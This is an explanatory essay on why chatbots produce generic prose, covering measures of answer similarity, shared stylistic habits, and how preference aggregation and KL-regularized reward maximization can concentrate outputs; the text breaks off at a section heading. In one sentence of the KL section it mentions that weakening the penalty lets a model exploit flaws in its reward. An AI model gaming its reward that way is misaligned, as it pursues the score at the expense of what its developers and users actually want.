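# Why Chatbots Write Generic Prose: The Competing Explanations and the Evidence for Each

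## What generic prose is and which stages of training could cause it

Chatbots built on large language models write fluent prose that many readers find interchangeable. The same few ideas recur in the same phrases and formats, whichever company built the model. The standard example is a request for a metaphor about time. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for one, fifty times each, and 604 of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The share was even higher among 43 older models with public weights, at 90.2% of 2,150 answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), which traces the pattern back through training, quotes a typical answer from the small open model Tulu 3.1: "Time is like a river, always flowing, never the same."

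"Generic prose" covers three separate facts about chatbots. The first is *variety loss*, where one model gives near-identical answers when users ask it the same open question many times. The second is *shared style*, where chatbots use certain words, phrasings and formats far more often than people do. The third is *cross-model convergence*, where models from different developers give the same answers or write in the same style. A popular explanation is that training averages the tastes of many human raters into one bland voice, but we need to distinguish these three facts before comparing it with other explanations.

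These facts can occur separately, so a cause may explain one and not the others. A model might tell the same story every time in prose unlike any other model's, or tell fifty different stories that all use the same figure of speech. If one company's raters dislike odd answers, that would narrow the range of answers its own model gives, but it wouldn't explain why another company's model, trained with different raters, gives the same answers.

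### Measuring sameness

The best-known measurement of how chatbots' answers lose variety and converge across models comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. From WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, they selected 26,070 requests that have many good answers and no single right one. They then chose 100 of these, such as a request for a motto for a self-help page, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, and cut off only the least likely words, so low-randomness sampling does not explain what they found.

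To compare the answers they used text embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Think of two such lists as arrows *u* and *v* starting from one point. Their cosine similarity is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

the cosine of the angle between the arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. For each model and request, Jiang and colleagues averaged this number over all pairs among the 50 answers. In 79% of cases the average exceeded 0.8.

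Answers from different models were nearly as close to each other, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, scored 0.81 against OpenAI's GPT-4o, and when both described a line of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models even produced the same motto word for word, though both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, which makes the coincidence less surprising. (The project also collected human ratings of such answers, which bear on the question of averaging.)

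A cosine similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret, mainly because there is no good baseline for comparison. Random pairs of answers to different requests score far lower, between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs share no topic, and Jiang and colleagues themselves call the comparison only a reference for the scale. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) also showed mathematically, in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, that for some simple models the number can be arbitrary, because it depends on technical choices in how the embeddings were fitted.

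Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from the original answers by pairing answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a metaphor of time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, depending on the method of sorting ideas, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from two texts answering the same question in a chatbot's register. Some effect remains, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. But the averages between different models start at this baseline, so they are weak evidence that the models converge on ideas.

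Counting what the answers say is more persuasive, and the river count needs no embeddings. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The river is also among the oldest human metaphors for time, and nobody has measured how often people would choose it if asked the same way. The team ran a small pilot with paid volunteers online but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

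Other studies compare models with people. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories by ten models with stories by people on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. Both human judges and automatic methods found the models' stories consistently more alike. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compares answers about feelings such as closeness to others. The models' response patterns correlate at 0.72 with one another and at 0.47 with people's. This second study doesn't measure prose style, but its result is consistent with the first. Models do seem to converge, though how much is uncertain.

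Models can still produce alternatives to the river. Some of the 750 newer answers compared time to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier, often in a list that also included the river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried changing the request, for example by casting the model as a poet known for startling images. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. An account of variety loss therefore has to explain why models put so much probability on so few of the acceptable answers, a condition researchers call *mode collapse*.

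Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open in their paper, listing pretraining data, alignment (training that fits answers to human preferences) and contamination by model-written text among the possibilities. In KQED's *The AI ‘Hivemind’*, a news story about the study, Jiang is more definite and blames alignment. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse*, on Gwern.net, also blames alignment and argues that the problem persists because preference training makes each answer look better, while the loss of variety shows only across many answers.

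### A figure of speech

Shared style needs a different kind of evidence, because it consists of habits that recur whatever the question. A familiar one is the correction "not X but Y", as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, named after the Greek term for this device, Boggia (2026) counted it in human texts and in texts from three sizes of Anthropic's Claude. In speeches, the models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words, against 14.9 for the human speakers. In informal answers to questions, they used it far less than people did, 1.3 times against 8.2. The other five genres showed no significant difference.

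This result is more interesting than "chatbots overuse it", but it is fragile. The human speeches were mostly at least a century old, the oratory comparison used fewer than twenty passages each from humans and models, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for the seven genres tested. All the models came from one developer, so the study cannot show that other developers' models share the style.

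Stronger evidence for that comes from Mandarin. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to models from five developers (OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google, Zhipu and Alibaba) and counted the equivalent construction. It was denser in every model's output than in a collection of human texts, by factors from 2.5 to 9.2. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the human writers were answering other prompts and used the construction only 38 times in all.

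The pattern also appears in English. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) reports that "rather than" appeared about seven times as often in 2026 papers on language technology as in papers from 2019. It also cites an industry study by Druck and colleagues, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used such corrective phrasing roughly 12 times as often as humans.

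Frequent use alone does not make a pattern a fault. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and "not X but Y" meets such a need when a writer is correcting a real misconception. Peng and colleagues had a Claude model sort 307 uses of "not X but Y" by whether the context gave any reason to reject X, and then audited the labels. The correction was accurate but unneeded in 52.8% of the language models' uses and in a third of the 33 human uses they could classify. For instance, one answer about Lionel Messi's World Cup title denied that the title came from his finally winning, which nobody had suggested.

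### The stages of training

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and each stage could affect its prose. In *pretraining*, they adjust the model until it is good at predicting the next word across a huge body of general text. The result is a *base model*, which continues the text it is given. For example, given the first half of a news report, it writes a second half. All later training is called *post-training*.

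*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to predict text as in pretraining, but the text now consists of *demonstrations*, which are example answers to users' requests. As the model learns to imitate them, it picks up the vocabulary and manner of whoever wrote them along with the content. SFT uses much less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the recipe of the open model Olmo 3, uses 2.1 million examples for SFT and then 150,000 preference pairs.

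A *preference pair* is two answers to one prompt, with a label showing which one a *rater* (a person or a model) preferred. The rater only compares the two answers, so the preferred one may not be good. Developers use these pairs in two main ways.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the developer first trains a second model, the *reward model*, to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones. Combining many raters' judgments into that single score is called *preference aggregation*. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training also applies a *KL penalty*, with strength β, that grows as the chatbot's output probabilities move away from those of the *reference model*, the model from which this reward training started.

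*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a reward model. It makes the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, so the raters' tastes still shape the chatbot's answers.

Many developers add *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this as replacing the reward model with a fixed rule, such as one that rewards a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The rule does not score wording, so any effect on style is a by-product. The training described in *Olmo 3* (2025) follows this order, with pretraining first, then SFT, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning.

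Developers of open models publish versions from before and after each training step, so researchers can check at which stage a habit appears. Peng and colleagues compared such versions from five model families. "Not X but Y" was more frequent after SFT than in the base model in all five, and rose again after DPO in both families where they could check. Three of the five public reward models they tested usually scored the original "not X but Y" wording above a reordered "Y, not X", even where the correction was unnecessary.

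Zamaraeva and colleagues got a different result. They had versions of the open model Tülu 3 write research papers, and "rather than" was no more common after DPO and reinforcement learning than after SFT. The two studies differ in language, task and phrase, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But both are limited because the small open models they tested show little overuse of such phrases. In the Mandarin study, ten of the twelve versions used the construction at about half the human rate or less, while all the commercial models were far above it. The models whose training stages outsiders can examine may therefore lack whatever makes the construction so common in commercial models.

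### Who writes the answers and who judges them

The averaging explanation assumes many human raters. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that professional workers produce the datasets for the most popular models. Developers hire them through data vendors, and a small contract might last six weeks and cost about $500,000. Companies also collect judgments from ordinary users by showing them two answers side by side or asking for a thumbs up or down.

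Models increasingly replace people in both writing demonstrations and judging responses. Early post-training relied on carefully written human demonstrations, but human effort now goes mostly into writing prompts and into very hard tasks. Models also made most of the judgments in the open datasets that Zamaraeva and colleagues examined. GPT-4 rated the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback and GPT-4o rated the 270,000 pairs in the Tülu 3 mixture, while the two datasets with human judgments, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, contained 7,000 and 22,000 pairs.

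Sometimes no person or model judges the answers in preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for one block of Olmo 3's preference data, the developers used answers from a large Qwen model as the chosen ones and answers from a much smaller Qwen model as the rejected ones. A GPT model judged another block. Training on such data can hardly average the tastes of many people, except to the extent that the judging model absorbed such an average in its own training.

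The balance between human and machine labels is unknown for the leading commercial chatbots. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, not even an open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. Nobody outside the companies can therefore check what the labels behind a commercial chatbot reward. Researchers instead study public datasets, small open models and the finished chatbots.

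### Too much of one author

Another view is that much of this needs no special cause in training. Every author has habits, and someone who read the same author in every email, school essay and product description would quickly tire of those habits, however good the writing was.

The arithmetic partly supports this view. For the "rather than" study, two of its authors labeled uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate without knowing which year each came from. One found 11.5% of the uses in the main 2026 sample annoying, and the other 8.3%. But repetition makes a paper more likely to annoy. If each use annoys with probability *p*, a paper with *k* uses contains at least one annoying use with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 10% and the paper has eight uses, the 2026 average, that probability is 57%. Across the whole collection, Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that about half the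 2026 papers contain a use that annoys a given reader.

But the same experiment is evidence that exposure isn't the whole explanation. The two labelers saw uses of the phrase from 2019 mixed in with recent ones, and one objected to 1.6% of the 2019 uses while the other objected to none. If they were just tired of the phrase, the old uses should have annoyed them too, so something about the recent uses is different.

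Of the three facts, the view best explains shared style. It can explain why readers notice and resent a habit they would forgive in a novelist, and it can account for a high count in one model, since every writer exceeds the average in something. It also makes variety loss less strange. A person asked fifty times for a metaphor for the same thing would probably repeat themselves, and D K and Hatzel found that the leading models' typical story resembles individual human stories, while the models lack the variety of human authors as a group. The view cannot explain cross-model convergence, because models from separate companies should write like separate authors, and readers' tiredness cannot cause five models to share a habit.

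### The candidate causes

Preference aggregation may combine many raters' tastes into a score that favors answers nobody dislikes. Reward maximization may concentrate probability on the top-scoring answers, limited only by the KL penalty, even when the scores record human taste perfectly. *Typicality bias*, a tendency of raters to prefer the more familiar wording when two answers are equally good, would bias the scores themselves toward commonplace prose. The raters' dialects may explain particular words, if developers hire people in places where those words are ordinary English. Length bias would reward long answers, and the padding and lists that come with them. The people who write the SFT demonstrations may pass on their own style, because the model is trained to imitate them. Training on another chatbot's answers may pass on that chatbot's habits, whether developers use the answers deliberately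 or collect them from the web by accident. Some of the habits may already be present in the base model, before raters compare any answers.

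## Averaging many raters into one score

A reward model gives each answer a single score, although the people whose judgments trained it have different tastes. The averaging explanation is that combining these tastes into one score favors generic prose. Suppose some raters love ornate prose and others hate it, while nobody strongly dislikes a plain, competent paragraph. Each distinctive style then does well only with its admirers, while the plain paragraph does fairly well with everyone. If the pooled score rewards this broad appeal, the chatbot learns to write prose that no rater would have picked as the best. In the popular version, from KQED's report on the Hivemind study, alignment favors safe, consensus-based answers and penalizes unconventional ones.

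This explanation doesn't require any rater to like bland prose, so it is consistent with how many readers complain about it. It could also explain why different models write alike. The average tastes of two large groups from the same population will be close even if individual tastes vary widely, so two companies with entirely different raters could still end up with nearly the same score. Whether the explanation works depends on how training combines the raters' judgments.

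### How preference pairs become scores

Developers usually turn preference pairs into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If answers *a* and *b* have scores *u*(*a*) and *u*(*b*), the probability that a rater prefers *a* is

P(*a* beats *b*) = e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

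The formula would suit raters who all had the same taste and sometimes slipped. Real raters differ, and the reward model never learns who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context" and prove what the fitted scores amount to when it is missing. Given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*,

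BC(*a*) = (1/*n*) Σ_*b* *p*(*a*, *b*),

where *n* is the number of answers and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*. An answer's Borda count is therefore its average success against the alternatives.

To see why, consider the point where the fit is best, so that moving any score up or down would make it worse. With the Bradley–Terry formula, this happens when each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

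Σ_*b* e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)) = Σ_*b* *p*(*a*, *b*).

The left side rises with *u*(*a*), so an answer that wins more often must get a higher score. (The proof also includes a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order.)

Borda count is better known as a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival placed below it. This version produces the same ranking as the one used for reward models, so we can work out how a reward model would rank responses by counting points.

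### Four styles and three groups of raters

Imagine three equally large groups of raters who rank four styles of prose as follows.

| Points | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | lyrical | dry | playful |
| 2 | plain | plain | plain |
| 1 | dry | playful | lyrical |
| 0 | playful | lyrical | dry |

Plain earns 6 points and every other style earns 4, although plain is nobody's first choice. Bradley–Terry scores also put plain first. Plain beats each rival by two groups to one, while each of the other three styles beats one of the others and loses to the other, so those three get equal scores. Plain's lead over them is ln 2, or about 0.69, which predicts that it will win two comparisons in three. A chatbot trained to earn the highest score would write plain prose for everyone, whereas one trained only on the first group's choices would write lyrical prose.

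This example illustrates the averaging explanation. The result doesn't depend on Borda count, since the plain style would also beat any single rival in a majority vote. Plain may even be the right choice for a chatbot that has to use one style with everybody.

Now suppose all three groups dislike plain prose and two share a favorite. The first group ranks the styles lyrical, dry, playful, plain. The second ranks them lyrical, playful, dry, plain, and the third playful, dry, lyrical, plain. Lyrical earns 7 points, playful 6, dry 5 and plain 0. The same procedure now picks an ornate style, which two groups rank first and the third ranks next to last. The chatbot's prose would be as uniform as before, but few readers would call it bland.

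Pooling doesn't inherently favor middling styles. A style that half the raters put first and half put last averages 1.5 points, and so does a style that half put second and half put third. Pooling therefore penalizes risky writing only if any particular piece of it pleases few raters and puts off many. That is plausible, because there are many ways to be distinctive and most readers enjoy only some of them, but it is an assumption about people's tastes and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

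Pooling loses the strength of people's feelings, because a reader who loves the lyrical answer and a reader who barely prefers it produce the same label. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count typically gives less weight to very strong likes and dislikes than an average of people's enjoyment would. This lowers the score of a style that a few people love, but it also raises the score of one that a few people hate.

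Their own example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the users who rate it come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for low-income students. Here too, the pooled reward follows the majority's preference instead of a compromise, so the chatbot learns to omit the grant, even though the students who need it lose far more than the others gain.

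### When one group outnumbers another

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, studied what a single reward does to minorities. When a developer pools several groups' choices, the fitted model aims at a weighted average of their preferences, with each group's share of the data as its weight. The paper proves that the parameters of this pooled model differ from those that would suit a particular group by at least

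ε(1 − η) / 4*D*,

where η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from those of the other groups, and *D* is a limit on the size of the numbers that describe an answer to the model. The smaller and more unusual the group, the worse the pooled model must fit it. A similar bound applies to the chatbot after training.

In their first experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to write film reviews. They used preferences from simulated raters, 80% of whom favored positive reviews and 20% short ones. Training on the pooled data produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. This result fits the averaging explanation poorly, because a short positive review would have pleased everyone, since the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about tone. The researchers did get short positive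 reviews when they gave each group its own reward model and trained the model to improve the score of whichever group was worst off.

A second experiment used Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the pooled reward model predicted the first group's choices with 66.8% accuracy and the second's with 70.4%. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy was 72.8% for the majority and 48.8% for the minority. When it was ten times as large, accuracy for the minority fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

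Neither experiment measured how generic the writing was, and all the raters were simulated. Still, both outcomes resemble the second worked example, where pooling favors the larger group's preference. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that training may amplify a slight majority in the labels into a strong default.

Pooling real human labels can also give a result between two preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels, and one on both, then tested them with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the pooled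 model in 25.1%. The pooled model's intermediate rate doesn't mean that it favored answers of an intermediate kind, because on each prompt it still had to favor one answer or the other.

### How well reward models follow people who disagree

Averaging ratings can only matter for prose if raters disagree about prose, and they do. For the second half of their study, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to 50 open-ended requests. Twenty-five people rated each answer from 1 to 5 or compared each pair of answers, whereas ordinary preference datasets have only a few judgments per item. The raters often disagreed, and for some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly across all the options. The criticism by Schaeffer and colleagues applies only to the other half of the study, which is about how similar the models' answers are.

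The team then compared the average human judgment with scores from six reward models and from language models acting as judges. Across all items, the Tulu 3 reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.404 with the human average, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. On the items that divided people most, this fell to about 0.15. The correlation for GPT-4o as a judge fell from 0.239 to as low as 0.032. Agreement also dropped when people considered the answers about equally good.

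The human figure in this comparison is itself an average over 25 people, so a reward model that had learned the average taste should follow it on contested answers too. To the extent that these models fail to do so, they capture the average poorly, so the result shouldn't be read as evidence that they average away people's differences.

Some of the drop is also a statistical effect. If people's ratings of an answer are spread over the whole scale, their average lands near the middle. Contested answers therefore have similar averages, and correlations shrink when the values being compared are close together. The averaging explanation requires the reward models' errors to favor the blander answer, and the study doesn't show whether they do.

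*Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that reward models represent a consensus about style. It tests them on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, matched so that neither text had the advantage in grammar, factual accuracy or length. Standard reward models agreed with the human choice 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Reward models that give their verdict by generating text did considerably better. A model that predicts people's taste in prose so poorly can't be averaging it accurately, though it might still have a consistent bias of its own.

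People's choices between chatbot and human prose also suggest that chatbot prose is not a compromise between different tastes. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and three chatbots to imitate 50 celebrated authors. Readers then compared the passages without knowing who had written them. Those with a graduate degree in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages. General readers with a college education preferred the chatbots' writing, with odds 1.82 times as high as for the human writing.

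The general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality. Their kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.08, against 0.41 for the experts. Because each choice was between two passages, pooling the choices could not produce a compromise. It could only select the passage that more people chose, which was usually the chatbot's. So the general readers seem to have shared a slight preference for chatbot prose, despite their many differences. Such a shared preference would be an alternative to the averaging explanation.

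### Rewards for one reader, one group or experts

A developer could test the averaging explanation directly by training a reward model on the ratings of one person, one group or a few experts, and seeing whether a chatbot trained with it writes less generic prose than one trained with a reward model that pools many raters. Several studies come close to this test.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) built a separate preference model for each of 101 readers of short fiction. They described 1,471 stories by 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, vocabulary range and swings in emotion, and trained each model to predict which of two stories its reader would prefer. The readers fell into two clusters. The first, mostly non-experts, cared more about readability and richness of language, and the second, mostly experts, cared more about how themes and feelings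 develop.

This supports the idea that individual readers' models would differ, but it also suggests that many non-experts have similar priorities, so training a chatbot on their separate models might change it in similar ways. Nobody used these models to train a chatbot. The method measured how much each feature mattered to a reader, but not whether the reader wanted more or less of it. The experts and non-experts also came from different datasets and judged different stories, which may account for some of the gap between the clusters.

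For groups, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes replacing the single reward with a small set of reward functions. Developers would choose the set so that the share of functions favoring an answer matches the share of people who favor it. Using different functions for different requests should preserve the variety of the population's preferences. In the first worked example, three functions, one for each group, would produce lyrical, dry and playful prose a third of the time each, and never plain prose. The argument is sound for that example, but someone would still have to show that a real chatbot's reward functions don't all favor the same familiar phrases.

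*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) provides the best evidence on expert judgment. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained a reward model on 1,000 chatbot passages, each paired with a professional writer's edit. On a benchmark of 4,729 judgments of writing quality, its choices matched people's 74% of the time, while leading chatbots and a highly ranked general reward model did little better than chance. When the model chose among several revisions of a draft, nine experienced writers agreed with its choice 66% of the time.

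So better judges can make a better reward. But this reward model also pooled the work of several writers, and it could still recognize good prose. The result points more to who judges and what they compare than to averaging. The study can't separate these influences, because it changed the people and the kind of data together and didn't train a version on a single writer.

Training on one author produces the largest effects. In the study of celebrated authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of one author at a time. A commercial detector flagged 97% of the passages from ordinary prompting as machine-written, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. The expert readers now preferred the AI passages to the human ones, for both quality and likeness to the author. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among experts. A model trained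 on one author can evidently write prose that isn't generic. But this was supervised fine-tuning, so it shows that good examples help and doesn't test whether pooling raters' judgments made the original prose bland.

Supervised fine-tuning also shows that data from many people need not reduce variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small chatbots on people's answers to three large surveys. They measured variety by the chance that two answers to the same question match. For three of the models, this chance was at first typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as high as among the people surveyed. After enough training, it came close to the human level for all four, because imitation training rewards a model for giving each answer as often as people do. So if averaging causes blandness, it must do so by reducing people's judgments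 to one score.

### A test that would settle it

None of these studies isolates the effect of aggregation. To do that, researchers would have to compare pooled and individual rewards while keeping the answers, the number of labels and the training method the same.

They would also need to start with varied answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers to everyday requests, written to express different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. But nearly all the English answers from 21 chatbots leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and the chatbots' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

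Raters usually choose among answers that a chatbot has written, so they seldom see the kinds of answers it rarely writes. In one study, when researchers sampled four answers from a chatbot in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, on average. Asking the chatbot for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Standard training methods learned the less common preferences poorly from the usual sets and much better from the diverse ones.

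This work concerns values, but the same problem would arise with style. If raters see only plain answers, their ratings can't show that some of them prefer lyrical prose. Even a reward model trained only on the ratings of someone with that preference would be unlikely to learn to favor lyrical prose. The blandness would come from the choice of candidate answers, before any ratings are averaged.

When the candidate responses vary, the averaging explanation and a bias shared by all raters predict different results. Suppose researchers trained one reward model on each rater's choices and another on everyone's, then used each model to train a separate copy of the same chatbot. If averaging causes blandness, only the copy trained with the pooled model should be bland, while the others should write distinctively and differ from one another. If raters share a bias, such as typicality bias (a liking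 for familiar wording), the copies trained for individual raters should be bland too.

Researchers could run a simpler version without training any chatbots. They could rank the same answers by each rater's judgments and by the pooled judgments, then check whether the blandest answers rank higher in the pooled list than in a typical rater's. The ratings Jiang and colleagues collected might support a rough attempt if enough of the same people judged many of the same answers.

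## Maximizing reward under a KL penalty

In the first worked example above, the plain style led each rival by about 0.69 points, enough to win two comparisons in three. But a chatbot trained to maximize those scores would write plain prose much more often than two times in three, because this kind of training turns small leads in score into very large leads in probability. The same would happen if the scores perfectly matched one rater's taste. Reward maximization is therefore a separate explanation from averaging, although the two can work together.

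### The objective and its solution

Take a single prompt. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the chatbot gives answer *y*, π₀(*y*) the probability that the reference model gives it, and *R*(*y*) its reward. RLHF adjusts the chatbot to make

*J*(π) = Σ_*y* π(*y*) *R*(*y*) − β Σ_*y* π(*y*) log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

as large as possible. The first sum is the average reward of the chatbot's answers. The sum after β is the KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot has moved from the reference model. Developers subtract it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, to keep the chatbot near the kind of text that the reward model learned to score and that already reads well.

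Finding the maximum is a calculus problem with one constraint: the probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves it with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device for handling such constraints. At the maximum, the derivative for every answer must be zero:

*R*(*y*) − β(log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(*y*) gives the optimal chatbot, which we can call *G*:

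*G*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) e^(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training that reached this optimum would multiply each answer's reference probability by e^(*R*(*y*)/β) and then rescale the results. DPO has the same optimum.

*Z* depends on every possible answer, so nobody can calculate it for a real chatbot. It cancels, however, when we compare two answers *a* and *b*:

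*G*(*a*) / *G*(*b*) = (π₀(*a*) / π₀(*b*)) × e^((*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*))/β).

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio to work out how varied the best possible chatbot would be.

### When one answer scores slightly higher

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to compare time to a river or to a thief, and the river answer scores 0.1 higher. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters will prefer the river answer only 52.5% of the time. Because the reference probabilities are equal, they cancel, and the optimal chatbot gives the river answer e^(0.1/β) times as often as the thief answer. That is about 7 times as often at β = 0.05, about 22,000 times at β = 0.01, and more than 10^43 times at β = 0.001, a setting that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common.

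The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) avoids this difficulty by working from the raters' choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a rater prefers *a* to *b* are e^(*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)). Training raises those odds to the power 1/β. If 80% of raters prefer *a*, the odds are 4 to 1, and at β = 0.1 they become 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1.

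The same calculation applies to the plain style, which raters prefer to each of the other three by 2 to 1. If the reference model uses all four styles equally often, then at β = 0.1 the optimal chatbot writes plain prose 1,024 times as often as each of the others, or 99.7% of the time. So if averaging gave bland prose even a slight advantage, this step would make bland prose nearly universal.

Slocum and colleagues illustrate the effect with two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. A small open model trained with DPO often gave the doctor the same name and the same relationship to the patient. In both sample stories they print, Dr. Amelia is caring for her father.

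### When answers score the same

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually produces tied rewards, because the checker gives every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0. When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential in the ratio formula equals 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. If the reference model gives one correct answer six times as often as another, the optimal chatbot does too, at any value of β.

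The more common answer can still take a larger share of the total. Suppose the reference model compares time to a river in 60% of its answers and to a thief in 10%, and the other 30% are poor. If both metaphors earn a reward of 1 and the poor answers earn 0, a small β removes nearly all the poor answers. The river then rises to 86% and the thief to 14%. The answers are less varied overall, but the river is still about six times as common as the thief. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) similarly argues that when a model becomes less random because it is more accurate, its correct answers need not become less diverse.

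Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a rare answer more likely relative to an equally good common one. Some recent projects, including Olmo 3, have dropped the penalty from reinforcement learning. According to *SAGE* (2026), weakening the penalty can widen the range of solutions a model finds, but often makes training unstable or lets the model exploit flaws in the reward.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely. Suppose the thief scores 0.1 higher, but the reference model favors the river by 6 to 1. The two are equally likely when β = 0.1 / ln 6, or about 0.056. A stronger penalty keeps the old cliché, the river, more likely, while a weaker one makes the thief the new favorite, by about 3,700 to 1 at β = 0.01. The chatbot uses both metaphors often only when β is in a narrow range around 0.056.

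GX-Chen and colleagues checked this prediction in a toy model with 100 possible outputs. The formula predicted that the preference between two high-reward outputs would switch at β ≈ 0.132, and in their runs it switched somewhere between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

These results imply that a chatbot can repeat one answer because that is the correct solution to the problem its developers set, not because the optimizer got stuck or explored too little. With a small β, or with tied rewards and a lopsided reference model, even a perfect optimizer with unlimited computing power would produce a chatbot that repeats itself.

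Another explanation is the direction of the KL penalty. The objective above uses the *reverse* KL divergence, and swapping the two models gives the *forward* version. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that methods based on reverse KL are prone to collapse. This fits a common view that reverse KL makes a model settle on one peak of a distribution, while forward KL makes it cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued that this view holds mainly for models too simple to fit several peaks, which language models are not. They also solved the forward version of the objective. Its optimum has a different formula but also never promotes a rare answer over an equally rewarded common one.

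### Changing the reward to keep good answers level

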